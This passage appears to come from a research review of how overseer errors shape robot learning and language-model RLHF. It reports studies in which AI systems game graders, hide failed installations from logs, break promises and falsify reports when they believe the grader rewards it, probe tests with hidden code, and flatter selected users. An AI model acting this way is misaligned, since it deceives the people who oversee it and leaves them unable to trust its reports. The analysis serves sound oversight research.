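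Suppose a robot can push the plug fully in, which takes 60 steps and works 90% of the time, or halfway in, which takes 30 steps and always works. With a discount factor of 0.98 and a reward of 1, full insertion is worth 0.27. If the operator accepts half-inserted plugs with probability $q$, half insertion is worth $0.55q$. Once the operator accepts about half of the half-inserted plugs, a policy that maximizes average return will learn to leave plugs half inserted, however good the corrections are.

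The methods would respond to this differently:

- **HIL-SERL** trained its classifier before the session, so tiredness during training would not change the reward. If the operator directly labelled each attempt instead, the robot would learn the shortcut.
- **GAINS** would treat inconsistent acceptance as a risk. If it compared only the lower half of the returns, it would keep choosing the full insertion until the operator accepted about 72% of half-inserted plugs. The policy's own training uses the average, however, and would start to favour the shortcut earlier.
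- **Q-OIL** would have no extra protection, because both of its critics use the same task reward.
- **SiLRI** might hold out longer if the operator's own corrections always pushed the plug fully in, since imitation would keep the policy close to them.
- ***ROVE*** would give extra weight to the false successes, because they look like unusually good outcomes.
- **RLIF** has no separate check to lose. A tired overseer who stops objecting to half-inserted plugs removes the only penalty for them.

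The table compares the errors that each method tolerates with its source of correct information and the overseers in its tests.

| Method | Error it tolerates | Independent check | Overseer tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | Slow or clumsy corrective actions | Success classifier trained before the robot practises | Real |
| RLIF | Poor corrective actions, if the timing is good | None; the reward is the overseer's timing | Mostly simulated; real on two robot tasks |
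| GAINS | Inconsistent timing | Success reward | Real timing with programmed corrections in simulation; fully real on two robot tasks |
| Q-OIL | Poor corrective actions, or ones that follow a different approach from the robot's | Success reward | Simulated and real |
| SiLRI | Corrective actions that vary in the same situation | Success classifier, partly retrained on the operator's labels | Real |
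| OHP-RL | Corrections that the policy has outgrown | Success classifier | Real |
| *ROVE* | Hesitation and fumbling after a takeover | Success and failure labels, and videos of people doing the task | Real, with skilled operators |

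## How far robustness to overseer error can go

An overseer can make many mistakes and still show a robot which of two actions is better. Suppose that in some position at the USB bench the robot can push the plug at a tilt, which is bad, or keep it straight, which is good. The overseer intervenes after the tilted push with probability $h$ and after the straight one with probability $f$. The robot tries each action $n$ times, and the learning program compares how often someone stepped in. On average the two rates differ by $h-f$. If the overseer's decisions are independent of one another, this difference has a standard error of

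$$\sqrt{\frac{h(1-h)+f(1-f)}{n}}.$$

A program that wants the expected difference to be three times its standard error therefore needs about

$$n\approx 9\,\frac{h(1-h)+f(1-f)}{(h-f)^2}$$

tries of each action.

| Bad actions stopped ($h$) | Good actions stopped ($f$) | Tries of each action |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 2 |
| 60% | 30% | 45 |
| 30% | 10% | 68 |
| 51% | 49% | 11,000 |

Between the first row and the second, the gap $h-f$ shrinks from 0.85 to 0.3. This alone multiplies the data needed by about eight, because the formula divides by the square of the gap. The second overseer's decisions also vary more, which raises the factor to about 26, although the formula is rough when the answer is as small as 2. The overseer in the third row misses most bad actions, but the ranking still eventually comes out right because it only requires $h$ to be larger than $f$.

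These numbers are for one pair of actions in one kind of situation. If the situation comes up in one attempt out of 100, trying each action 45 times takes 9,000 attempts. The whole USB training run was equivalent to about 417 full-length attempts. A neural network can reduce the number of attempts needed by pooling data from similar situations, as long as the overseer behaves the same way in all of them.

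Knowing where feedback is unreliable can reduce the amount needed. In *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, a working paper, Gaikwad (2025) considers a person who compares pairs of outputs and whose answers lean only slightly one way in some fraction of cases. If that fraction is 1% and the answers there split 60–40, a majority vote needs about 230 answers from those cases to cut the expected loss a hundredfold. Collecting that many means going through about 23,000 cases, so a program that flags the difficult ones spares the person about 99% of the comparisons.

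The vote works only if the way the person's answers lean depends on which output is better. Gaikwad's formal model doesn't seem to meet this condition. When the better output changes from A to B, the person in the model switches from favouring the better output to favouring the worse one, and so keeps choosing A. The answers look the same in both cases, so no number of them is enough to tell which output is better.

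### Blind spots

A *blind spot* is a kind of situation in which $h$ equals $f$. Suppose the gripper hides the slot and the corrector, who can't see the plug, steps in 20% of the time whether it is tilted or straight. The denominator in the formula is then zero. Each intervention is equally likely under "the tilt is bad" and "the tilt is fine", so it multiplies the odds between them by 0.2/0.2, or 1, and the odds stay the same even after a million attempts.

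If the corrector stops good actions more often than bad ones ($f > h$), more data makes the result worse. For example, if the corrector stops 20% of bad actions and 40% of good ones in some position, then after about 90 tries of each, the program's evidence will favor the bad actions by three standard errors.

Overall accuracy figures can hide both problems. For example, an overseer might have $h=0.9$ and $f=0.05$ in 95% of situations, but a blind spot in the other 5%, where both rates are 0.2. The overall rates would then be $h=0.865$ and $f=0.0575$, which look excellent.

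Some blind spots matter less because the hidden error has visible consequences later. If a tilt the corrector can't see jams the plug in full view two seconds afterwards, the corrector will step in then, and a critic can propagate the penalty for the jam back to the tilt. But a scratch underneath the connector may never come into view, so the robot may never be penalized for it.

Another way to handle overseer error is to check rewards from other vantage points. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) analyses a learner whose reward readings may be false in some states. The paper proves that treating the readings as evidence, rather than maximizing them, is not enough. With ten risky states and readings that may be false in two of them, such a learner can still lose 0.9 per step out of a maximum of 1. The learner can recover the true rewards if it can assess every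 state from at least one vantage point known to be sound. Otherwise, it needs more than $2q$ vantage points for each state when at most $q$ of them are faulty. With one faulty vantage point, three are enough, because the two sound ones outnumber it.

This result applies better to broken sensors than to people, as the paper acknowledges. Three reviewers watching the same blocked camera effectively provide one view. Without a limit on the number of faulty views, the learner can't distinguish true readings from consistently false ones.

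### Goals and errors

So far, the good action was known and only the overseer's reliability was in doubt. The problem is harder if the learner also has to work out what the overseer wants. An overseer who always pauses in front of the slot may be protecting the connector or hesitating, and the recording looks the same either way.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed how general this problem is. They model a person as a reward function $R$, which represents the person's goals, and a *planner* $p$, which turns those goals into behaviour and includes all the person's skill and error. The learner sees only the resulting policy, $\pi=p(R)$. For any reward function, some planner produces the observed behaviour. For example, a planner can ignore the reward and always output $\pi$. Watching the person for longer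 doesn't help, because the proof already assumes that the learner knows the policy perfectly.

The natural reply is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the planner and the reward. Three absurd explanations turn out to be among the simplest:

- The person wants nothing and follows a fixed rule.
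- The person wants to perform exactly the actions they perform, and does so flawlessly.
- The person wants the opposite of everything they do, and always picks the worst action available.

Each of these needs little more than a description of the behaviour itself. A realistic explanation also has to describe the person's biases in detail, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that realistic explanations are longer, based on examples and on the failure of past attempts to find a short one.

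Their argument about reversed goals doesn't depend on that conjecture. Reversing the sign of the reward in a realistic explanation, and having the planner reverse it back, leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds only a few symbols to the program. Simplicity is therefore not enough to distinguish a person who wants the plug in the slot, and is fairly good at getting it there, from one who wants it out and is equally bad at that.

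People training a robot don't take the second possibility seriously because they already know what the task is. Armstrong and Mindermann call such knowledge a *normative assumption*. They point out that people often agree about one another's goals and mistakes, so people must share some of these assumptions. HIL-SERL's success classifier has a built-in assumption that a seated plug is the goal. The theorem still allows a system to learn from flawed people, but part of the information has to come from outside their behaviour. Similarly, no rule for choosing among the lander's unpenalized policies suited every task.

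### Assumptions and known-answer tests

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how much such assumptions help. They simulated twelve kinds of people, including short-sighted, overconfident and underconfident ones, moving around small grid worlds. They trained a neural network to learn how each person planned, then used it to infer the person's goals. They scored the inferred goals by how much of the available reward a perfect planner would collect by pursuing them.

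| Assumption about the person | Share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Makes no errors | 67% |
| Makes only random errors | 80% |
| Errors unknown; starts from the assumption that the person plans well | 86% |
| Errors unknown; goals known for some tasks | 90% |
| Errors unknown; neither of these aids | 3% |

The last row of the table shows Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem in practice. Either aid was enough to avoid the collapse, but the known-goal tasks took up 7,000 of the 8,000 demonstrations. All methods in the table also assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, which Shah and colleagues call a strong assumption. The neural network also added errors. When the simulated person made no mistakes, an exact planner recovered 98% of the reward, while the learned planners recovered about 87%.

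When a task has a known goal, the developer can check the overseer's judgments against the right answers. On the USB bench, the developer could stage tilted and straight pushes and measure $h$ and $f$ directly. Estimating a true $h$ of 0.9 to within 0.1 (two standard errors) takes about 36 staged failures. That is practical for one kind of failure but not for hundreds of kinds.

The test also has to fit the suspected error. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) study a person who repeatedly chooses among options with unknown success rates, while an observer sees only the choices. If the person overlooks one success in five, an option that succeeds half the time looks to them like one that succeeds 40% of the time. They then behave exactly as an unbiased person would if the true rate were 40%, so the observer can only guess which of the two people they are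 watching.

Biechy and colleagues then let the observer force a run of failures. Someone without bias gives up on the option, but someone with confirmation bias, who discounts failures of an option they already believe in, keeps choosing it, which reveals the bias. The test does not expose a person who overlooks successes, because that person perceives failures correctly. Similarly, a developer who stages tilted pushes in plain view learns nothing about $h$ where the gripper blocks the view.

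Another remedy is to combine two flawed training signals. Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards*, trained policies for Atari games and simulated highway driving on human corrections and a rough, partly wrong reward. Their program first raises the critic's value for each corrected action until it exceeds the alternatives by a set margin. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the rough reward then spreads these values to other states. Each signal made up for faults in the other. The researchers attribute this to the two signals usually being wrong in different situations. The method therefore has no remedy where both are wrong.

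### When the model of the overseer is slightly wrong

No description of human error will be exactly right, so it matters how much damage a small mistake in it can do. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved that the damage can be large in some cases and is limited in others.

The negative result holds for any task with continuous actions. No matter how closely the learner's model must match the real person in every state, there is a possible person for whom the learner infers a goal with a squared error more than half the largest possible. The proof changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the data. For example, the person might steer like everyone else but, under one particular goal, have a huge preference for moving the SpaceMouse by exactly the recorded amount. Hong and colleagues consider such a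 person too contrived to be likely.

Their good news requires a smoothness condition. Roughly, as the number describing the goal increases, an action that has become less attractive must not become more attractive again. If $\theta^*$ is the person's true goal, $\tilde\theta$ the inferred one, and $D$ the average gap between the model's and the person's action probabilities, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\le\frac{2}{c}\,D,$$

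where $c$ measures how strongly the condition holds. Halving the error in the model halves the bound. The researchers also collected Lunar Lander flights from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the model came closer to a policy that imitated these people, the inferred goal improved steadily.

Skalse and Abate (2024) object in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that the encouraging results on robustness rely on assumptions that are too strong, including that a single reward function fits the data best. They compare reward functions by how they rank policies, and find that an arbitrarily small mistake about the person's discount factor can produce a reward function almost unrelated to the true one.

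The reason is that many reward functions lead to the same behaviour. If $\Phi$ is any function that gives each state a number, $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ can be added to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ without changing how someone with discount factor $\gamma$ acts. Over a whole attempt, these additions cancel, apart from a constant that depends on the starting state. But if the person's factor is 0.99 and the learner assumes 0.98, $0.01\,\Phi(s')$ is left over at each step. This can be large because nothing limits the size of $\Phi$. If $\Phi$ is 1,000 in some state, the leftover is 10, which outweighs a success reward of 1.

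The two papers disagree less than they seem to. In Hong and colleagues' lander test, the only unknown part of the goal was a single number, the position of the landing pad, which leaves no room for an arbitrary $\Phi$. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the possible rewards to avoid their result, provided that the true reward stays in the set. A rough model of the overseer can therefore be enough for a developer who knows the task except for one or two quantities, but a developer who hopes to learn the whole goal from behaviour can't count on a rough model being enough.

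The kind of mistake also matters. A common model assumes that people choose an action with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q(s,a)}$, where a higher $\beta$ means fewer random errors. Skalse and Abate note that a wrong $\beta$ only rescales the inferred reward, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

Mistaking a systematic error for a random one does much more harm. In simulations for *Human irrationality* (2021), errors did far more damage when the learner's model assumed the wrong type of error than when it assumed the right one. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward because the large one is too far away for them to take into account. A learner that treats all errors as random slips infers that the small reward is nearly as good as the large one.

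A learner can also be wrong about which options the person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) describes a shopper who picks a flashy package because they couldn't properly judge the cheaper one, and a robot that infers a taste for flashy packaging. In the worst case, the person's choice is the worst of the options the robot thinks they had, and the robot's estimate shifts strongly toward the opposite of the true reward. Other mistakes about the options are milder, so a designer who is unsure can choose assumptions that make those more likely.

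### Overseers less able than the system

The person correcting a robot usually understands the USB task better than a robot that is just starting to learn it. But a system that knows more than its overseer could either learn the overseer's mistakes or recognize and disregard them.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) introduced a way to study this with language models. Researchers train a strong model, the student, on labels from a weaker one, the supervisor, and compare it with a copy trained on correct labels. The usual score is the *performance gap recovered*:

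$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{supervisor}}{\text{student trained on correct labels}-\text{supervisor}}.$$

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the copy 90%, the score is 0.5, because the student has closed half the gap between the supervisor and the copy. In the original experiments, a GPT-4-level model trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model recovered a substantial part of the gap.

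Those students did copy some of the supervisor's mistakes. In many cases, they agreed with the supervisor more often than the supervisor was right. If a supervisor is right on 70% of questions and the student agrees with it on 85%, the two must share mistakes on at least 15% of questions, which is at least half of the supervisor's mistakes. The students copied less when training also rewarded them for confident answers, including ones that contradicted the supervisor.

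Later theory explains which mistakes get through. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, analyse students that learn by linear methods. In the simplest case, the supervisor's error has a part $e_{\parallel}$ that the student is able to represent and a part $e_{\perp}$ that it isn't. The squared errors are then

$$\text{supervisor}=\lVert e_{\parallel}\rVert^2+\lVert e_{\perp}\rVert^2,\qquad \text{student}=A+\lVert e_{\parallel}\rVert^2,$$

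where $A$ is the error the student would make even with correct labels. The student copies the first part in full and filters out the second, so it beats its supervisor when the second part is larger than $A$. Li and Cai give an example with two cases in which the supervisors' average error is 5, yet the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. With $A=2$, this happens if the error splits into 1 and 4 in one case and into 4 and 1 in the other.

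A student that can represent more therefore has a lower $A$, but it can also reproduce more of the supervisor's mistakes. If it could represent everything and matched the labels exactly, it would copy every mistake. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists several explanations of why students do better than that. Some depend on the student's greater capacity, and others on penalties that keep it from fitting the labels too closely or on stopping its training before it learns the mistakes.

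Other recent theory also separates noise from systematic error. In the linear models of *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026), the student strongly damps the teacher's random errors in the parts of the problem the student has not yet fitted, but the teacher's blind spots limit its performance. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), a student whose earlier training has brought it close to the right solution can surpass its supervisor, as long as the pull of the supervisor's systematic errors is weak compared with how steeply the true loss rises away from that solution. Earlier training has the same role here as the prior policy had for the lander.

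*Trust Functions* (2026) has the student work out which labels to trust. It identifies confidently wrong labels as a particular danger, because they can destabilize training when the new cases differ from the old ones. But Li and Cai prove that unlabelled data can't always show even whether the student has improved on its supervisor. They construct two worlds that only information about the correct answers can distinguish, because the inputs, the supervisors' labels and the trained students are the same in both. In one world, a student does worse than its supervisor, with an error of 4.25 against 3.25, while in the other it does better, with an error of 8.25 against 11.25.

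A few correct answers may be enough to choose how much weight to give each of $m$ supervisors, because that choice involves at most $m-1$ unknown quantities, however large the student is. The proof covers linear methods, so it is only suggestive for large neural networks in which all parameters are trained.

The most striking experimental result also relied on correct answers. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two of the company's researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 on a pair of small language models. Copies of Claude then worked on the problem for five more days, at a cost of about $18,000, and reached 0.97. Calculating a PGR requires correct answers, and the copies had access to a server that scored their attempts. Although the student learned from weak labels, the copies had an independent check at every step of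 their search for a training method.

Anthropic found that the copies gamed even that check in ways the researchers had not expected. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gains vanished in production. The experiment is good evidence that the remaining gap can be almost closed when someone can grade the results, but much weaker evidence about a student whose supervisor makes mistakes that nobody can grade.

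### Which errors need an independent check

How much an overseer's errors harm training depends more on whether the learner can still tell good actions from bad ones than on how often the overseer is wrong.

| Overseer error | Can a learner tolerate it? | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Random misses and needless interventions | Yes, if $h$ exceeds $f$ in every kind of situation | Data in proportion to $1/(h-f)^2$, and more for rare situations |
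| Systematic error of a known type | Often, if little about the goal is unknown | Known-answer tests for each kind of situation |
| Systematic error of an unknown type | Only if other knowledge outweighs it | Strong earlier training, or an independent check |
| Blind spot ($h=f$) | Not from interventions, unless the consequences show later | An independent check |
| More objections to good actions than to bad ones ($h<f$) | No; more data strengthens the wrong ranking | An independent check |

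The check doesn't have to be perfect. One that flags 90% of bad actions and 10% of good ones can rank a pair of actions after about three tries of each. If the overseer's blind spot comes up in 1% of attempts, the developer has to check six attempts if they know where it is, or about 600 if they don't. But if the success classifier uses the same blocked camera as the overseer, it will have the same blind spot, and no number of attempts will be enough.

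## The same errors in human feedback to language models and software agents

A robot's gripper can block a person's view of the task, and someone who judges a language model's answer may likewise see very little of how the model produced it. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, point out that people who rate ChatGPT's answers don't see the web pages it read. Software agents, which are language models that run commands and edit files on a computer, do even more of their work out of sight. Most of the errors people make with robots have a counterpart in feedback to language models and software agents, but some counterparts are much closer than others.

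### From takeovers to comparisons

Developers commonly train language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. In a simple version, a human rater sees two outputs and picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a network that predicts what people will prefer. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) covers both robots and language models, and counts corrections as a form of human feedback.

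Rating finished outputs removes most of the timing problem, because a rater can't take over too late. Raters also don't have to do the task themselves, so the clumsiness that Teegavarapu and colleagues measured at the controls has no direct counterpart when people compare outputs. Clumsiness is a problem again when people write model answers or edit an agent's code, and lateness is when someone watches an agent work and can stop it.

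Inconsistency is a closer match. Researchers often assume that a rater prefers output $a$ to output $b$ with probability

$$P(a\succ b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,(G(a)-G(b))}},$$

where $G$ is the total reward an output deserves and $\beta$ measures how reliable the rater is. If $a$ is better by one point, a rater with $\beta=1$ picks it 73% of the time and one with $\beta=0.2$ picks it 55% of the time. Short deadlines and unfamiliar subjects would plausibly lower $\beta$. A program needs roughly 33 comparisons to distinguish the first rater's preference from a coin toss by three standard errors, and 900 for the second. This is the same kind of random error as an operator's scattered takeovers, and more data cures it in the same way.

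Raters can also disagree because they want different things, a case Lang and colleagues exclude by assuming a single evaluator. If 60% of raters like short answers and 40% like detailed ones, the reward model learns a mild preference for short answers, and training can then make the language model give everyone short answers. Hiring more raters makes the 60% estimate more precise but doesn't resolve the disagreement.

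The more worrying case is a group of raters who all lean the same way. Imagine that half of a model's answers sound confident and half sound cautious, and that both kinds are equally accurate. Hurried raters approve 70% of the confident answers and 50% of the cautious ones. If training copies each answer in proportion to its approval, the share of confident answers changes by

$$\Delta\bar z=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w}=\frac{0.05}{0.6}\approx 0.083,$$

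where $w$ is an answer's approval rate and $z$ is 1 for a confident answer and 0 for a cautious one. The share rises from 50% to 58% in one round and to 97% after ten. Average approval climbs from 60% to 69% along the way, so a developer who tracks approval would see steady progress in a model that had learned nothing except its tone.

The formula is a simple form of the Price equation from evolutionary biology. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies it to reinforcement learning. In a toy experiment, the researchers rewarded a simple policy only for the quality of its actions. Another trait that they had made correlate with quality still became more common. When they reversed the correlation, the trait became rarer. The trait could not spread if no available action displayed it.

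The nearest counterpart in robot training is the operator's detour, which policies copied because it recurred. But a robot that imitates can learn only what its operators did, whereas a language model trained on approval moves toward whatever people like, including things nobody demonstrated and raters might not notice they like. Lang and colleagues cite Denison and colleagues (2024) and Wen and colleagues (2024) as detailed evidence that deceptive behaviour can emerge when evaluators have limited time or see only part of what happened.

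### The error message that disappears

Lang and colleagues show how a software agent can learn to hide its failures when the person judging it sees only part of what it does. Their agent has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a software package that needs them. A person judges the work from a log of messages. After installing the drivers, the agent can stop, try to install CUDA normally, or try it with a command that discards error messages. A successful installation appears in the log either way. But if the installation fails and the agent has discarded the errors, the log looks the same as if the agent had stopped after installing the drivers.

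Installing the drivers earns 1 point, and installing CUDA earns another 10. A failed attempt to install CUDA loses 5 points, and hiding the failure loses another $r$ because the person dislikes it. In this example, $r$ is 1 and the CUDA installation succeeds half the time. Including the point for the drivers, an honest failure totals −4 points and a hidden one totals −5.

A person who sees a log showing only the drivers has to guess what happened. If they think a hidden failure is as likely as an agent that stopped early, they value the log at −2, the average of −5 and 1. A hidden failure therefore looks two points better than an honest one, although it is one point worse. With $\beta=1$, the person would prefer the hidden failure 88% of the time, compared with 27% if they had full information.

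| What the agent does after installing the drivers | True average reward | Average reward as the person sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 |
| Tries to install CUDA and shows errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries to install CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 |

RLHF trains the agent on the right-hand column, so it learns to hide errors. The person in this example is hardly gullible, since they already suspect a hidden failure half the time. Lang and colleagues calculate that hiding errors pays whenever the person's suspicion is below

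$$\frac{5}{5+r}.$$

With a penalty of $r=1$, the person would have to be more than 83% sure of a hidden failure before honesty led to a higher rating. With a penalty of 20, 20% would be enough. The threshold falls as the penalty rises because a person who hates hidden failures marks down any log that might contain one.

Feedback from a suspicious person can also make an agent perform worse. If CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, the best choice is to stop after installing the drivers, which earns 1 point. But someone who is 90% sure that a short log hides a failure values that choice at −4.4. Trying the installation with visible errors is worth −2.5 on average, and the person values it correctly, so the agent learns to make an attempt that will probably fail to prove that it is not hiding anything. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*, which means giving up real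 reward so that the person underestimates the work less. Hiding the errors is an example of *deceptive inflation*, in which the agent looks better because the person overestimates its work more.

In a second example, too much trust causes a different failure. The agent installs the programming language Python and may then add NumPy, a package for numerical work. This time a successful installation is silent, and the log shows only errors. A person who is 90% sure that silence means success gives nearly full credit to an agent that never tried to install NumPy, so the agent learns not to try. This closely resembles a robot's learning program treating the corrector's silence as approval, except that here the person makes the mistake.

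Lang and colleagues prove that when each state of the computer always produces the same log, and RLHF prefers a worse policy to the best one, the preferred policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof assumes that the person doesn't know the agent's policy. Someone who reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the agent behaved would make no such errors on average, even without a log. Few overseers know a system that well, and training keeps changing it.

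A program can correct for some of this if it knows what the person believes on seeing each log. The researchers tested this on four small cases with a simulated person whose beliefs the program knew exactly. Ordinary RLHF found the best policy in none of them. The corrected version found it in three, though the researchers attributed one of those to luck. It failed in the fourth because the feedback lacked information that no model of the person could supply. A successful CUDA installation looks the same whether or not the agent would have hidden an error, so the feedback determines only the average value of the two kinds of success. If the person thinks both are equally likely, the feedback fits a value of 11 for each as well as it fits 1 for success by an agent that would have shown an error and 21 for success by one that would have hidden it. An agent trained on the second pair of values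 will hide errors.

A person overseeing a software agent has the same kind of blind spot as a robot's overseer, and more data can't remove it here either. But a gripper usually hides the slot because of where the camera is, whereas a software agent's choice of command determines what the person will see. Robots can exploit a camera angle too. Lang and colleagues mention an earlier study in which evaluators misjudged the movements of a simulated robot hand. But a software agent on a computer has many more ways to do this than a robot at a bench.

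These examples have seven possible states and a few actions. They show which behavior the reward encourages, but not how often real agents adopt it.

### Learning what the grader wants

The robots that avoided correction or came to rely on it could learn to do so by trial and error, without representing the person involved. A language model has been trained on text about people, training and tests, so it can also work out what would earn a high score and do that.

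Researchers distinguish *reward-hacking*, which means doing something the designers did not intend that earns a high reward, from *reward-seeking*, which means working out what would be rewarded and acting on it. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) gives the example of a well-known simulated boat that spun in place to collect reward. The boat was reward-hacking, but it couldn't have been reward-seeking because it had no concept of reward. The same is true of the hovering lander. A language model that decides not to fake a test result because a grader would probably notice is reward-seeking without reward-hacking, and its behaviour looks perfect.

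That makes reward-seeking hard to measure. When the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that cares about the grader and one that cares about the developers' wishes do the same thing. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believed. They wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and training manuals, in which the grader preferred one style of programming and another party preferred the opposite. After training one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped, they calculated

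$$\text{gap}=R(G_f,D_{\neg f})-R(G_{\neg f},D_f).$$

Here $R$ is how often a copy uses style $f$, and the brackets show which style its documents attributed to the grader $G$ and which to the other party $D$. A positive gap means that the model favors the style attributed to the grader. The researchers needed the second party because a model told only about the grader might adopt the style on the assumption that users wanted it too.

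The method was applied to four stages of a reinforcement learning run for a version of OpenAI's o3 model without safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later stages sided more strongly with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. This trend was strong in some tests and weak or uncertain in others. When the conflict was between two parties other than the grader, the gap between them changed comparatively little.

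A test of honesty gave more striking results. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could complete its task only by using that tool. The documents described either a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who wanted honesty, or a grader that rewarded honesty and leaders who wanted the task finished.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
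|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late model's 87% was close to its rate before it had seen any of the documents. Believing that the grader rewarded honesty changed the model's behavior more, making it keep its promise most of the time. Someone who tested only the copy with that belief would have found the model unusually honest. The same pattern appeared in a second test, where the model could avoid trouble by falsifying a report.

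The robots in these experiments don't adapt in this way. A robot's policy shifts only after many interventions, and a new overseer with different habits has to teach it again. The o3 copies received no reward for following the grader during the extra training. They only read documents about what the grader rates highly, and the documents never showed a model acting on that information. So a language model could adapt to a change of overseer as soon as it learned of the change.

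The grader in this study also differed from a human corrector. It was a program that scores answers automatically, more like HIL-SERL's success classifier than the person with the SpaceMouse, so the results are poor evidence about human raters. But they also complicate reliance on an independent check, because a capable model can learn about the check too. Højmark and colleagues describe an evaluation by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests it would face. The robot arm on the USB bench, by contrast, has no access to the program that judges its camera images.

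The evidence that training increases reward-seeking comes from one training run and mostly short programming tasks. Models that had learned to cheat on coding tests provide some support. In one such version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the average gap in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original. In a version of the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points, compared with 2. However, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) failed to reproduce the main finding on Olmo 3, an openly documented model with versions published from before and after reinforcement learning. Either Olmo's training did not produce reward-seeking or the method missed it. Højmark and colleagues had warned that their documents needed a lot of adjustment and that a null result on a new model would be hard to interpret.

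### Why varied training might matter

The models may differ because some had more varied training than others. *Physics of RL* proposes that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely, and supports this with a mathematical toy model. In that model, reward-seeking comes to dominate by the end of training if the tasks are varied enough, even when it starts out very rare.

Suppose a training run consists of 10,000 attempts, split evenly among 10 kinds of task. A narrow habit that works on one kind of task can earn reward at most 1,000 times, while working out what the grader wants could earn reward on all 10,000 attempts. With 1,000 kinds of task, the narrow habit can earn reward at most 10 times, but the general strategy could still earn it 10,000 times. When a robot instead spends two and a half hours inserting one kind of plug, a narrow habit can earn reward on every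 attempt.

Understanding the task and doing it properly is also a general strategy, though, and it earns reward everywhere if the graders judge correctly. Variety should favour both general strategies over narrow habits. Which of the two the model learns then depends on how often the graders reward something other than good work, and on which strategy the model tends to try first. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* suggests that models do find ways to earn reward without doing good work. It describes training language models in four kinds of environment with deliberate flaws, including one that let a model evaluate itself. The models often learned to exploit the flaws without any instruction to do so.

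Researchers have also begun to measure these pressures directly. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for quantifying which training pressures make a trait more common. Researchers can use it to test arguments about reward-seeking that have so far been mostly verbal.

### Flattery, and telling people apart

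Human raters and users differ from one another, whereas a grader is the same for every answer. A model that can tell people apart may learn to treat them differently.

In an invented example, 10% of users enjoy flattery and the other 90% dislike it. Both groups approve 60% of plain answers. Those who enjoy flattery approve 90% of flattering answers, while the others approve 50%.

| Policy | Average approval |
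|---|---|
| Never flatter | 60% |
| Flatter everyone | 54% |
| Flatter only those who enjoy it | 63% |

Training on approval would discourage general flattery but encourage flattery targeted at users who approve of it. An auditor who sampled 20 users at random would find about two who had been flattered, and both would be satisfied with the system. Kaufmann and colleagues list related possible pitfalls of RLHF, in which a system might learn to exploit errors in human judgement or to influence people so that their feedback becomes easier to satisfy.

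The parallel with robots is only loose. A policy could adapt to the average habits of the people who corrected it, but HIL-SERL's cropped images would hardly let it identify who was holding the controller. Even a robot with a wider view would need many encounters with each kind of corrector before it could adapt to them. A language model, by contrast, can often pick up a user's opinions, mood and expertise from a few sentences of conversation.

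To check their measurements, Højmark and colleagues also trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On three other tests, the version trained to please users still favored the grader slightly over users, on average. The original model already leaned toward the grader, and the researchers think the new training was too weak to reverse that. A model can therefore flatter its users in conversation and still follow something else when that conflicts with what users want.

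### Approving one command after another

Many coding agents can ask the user for permission before they run a command or change a file. The user, like a person correcting a robot late in training, then has to watch for a rare bad action among many good ones. Research on vigilance and rare targets suggests that the user will miss more of the bad actions as the session goes on.

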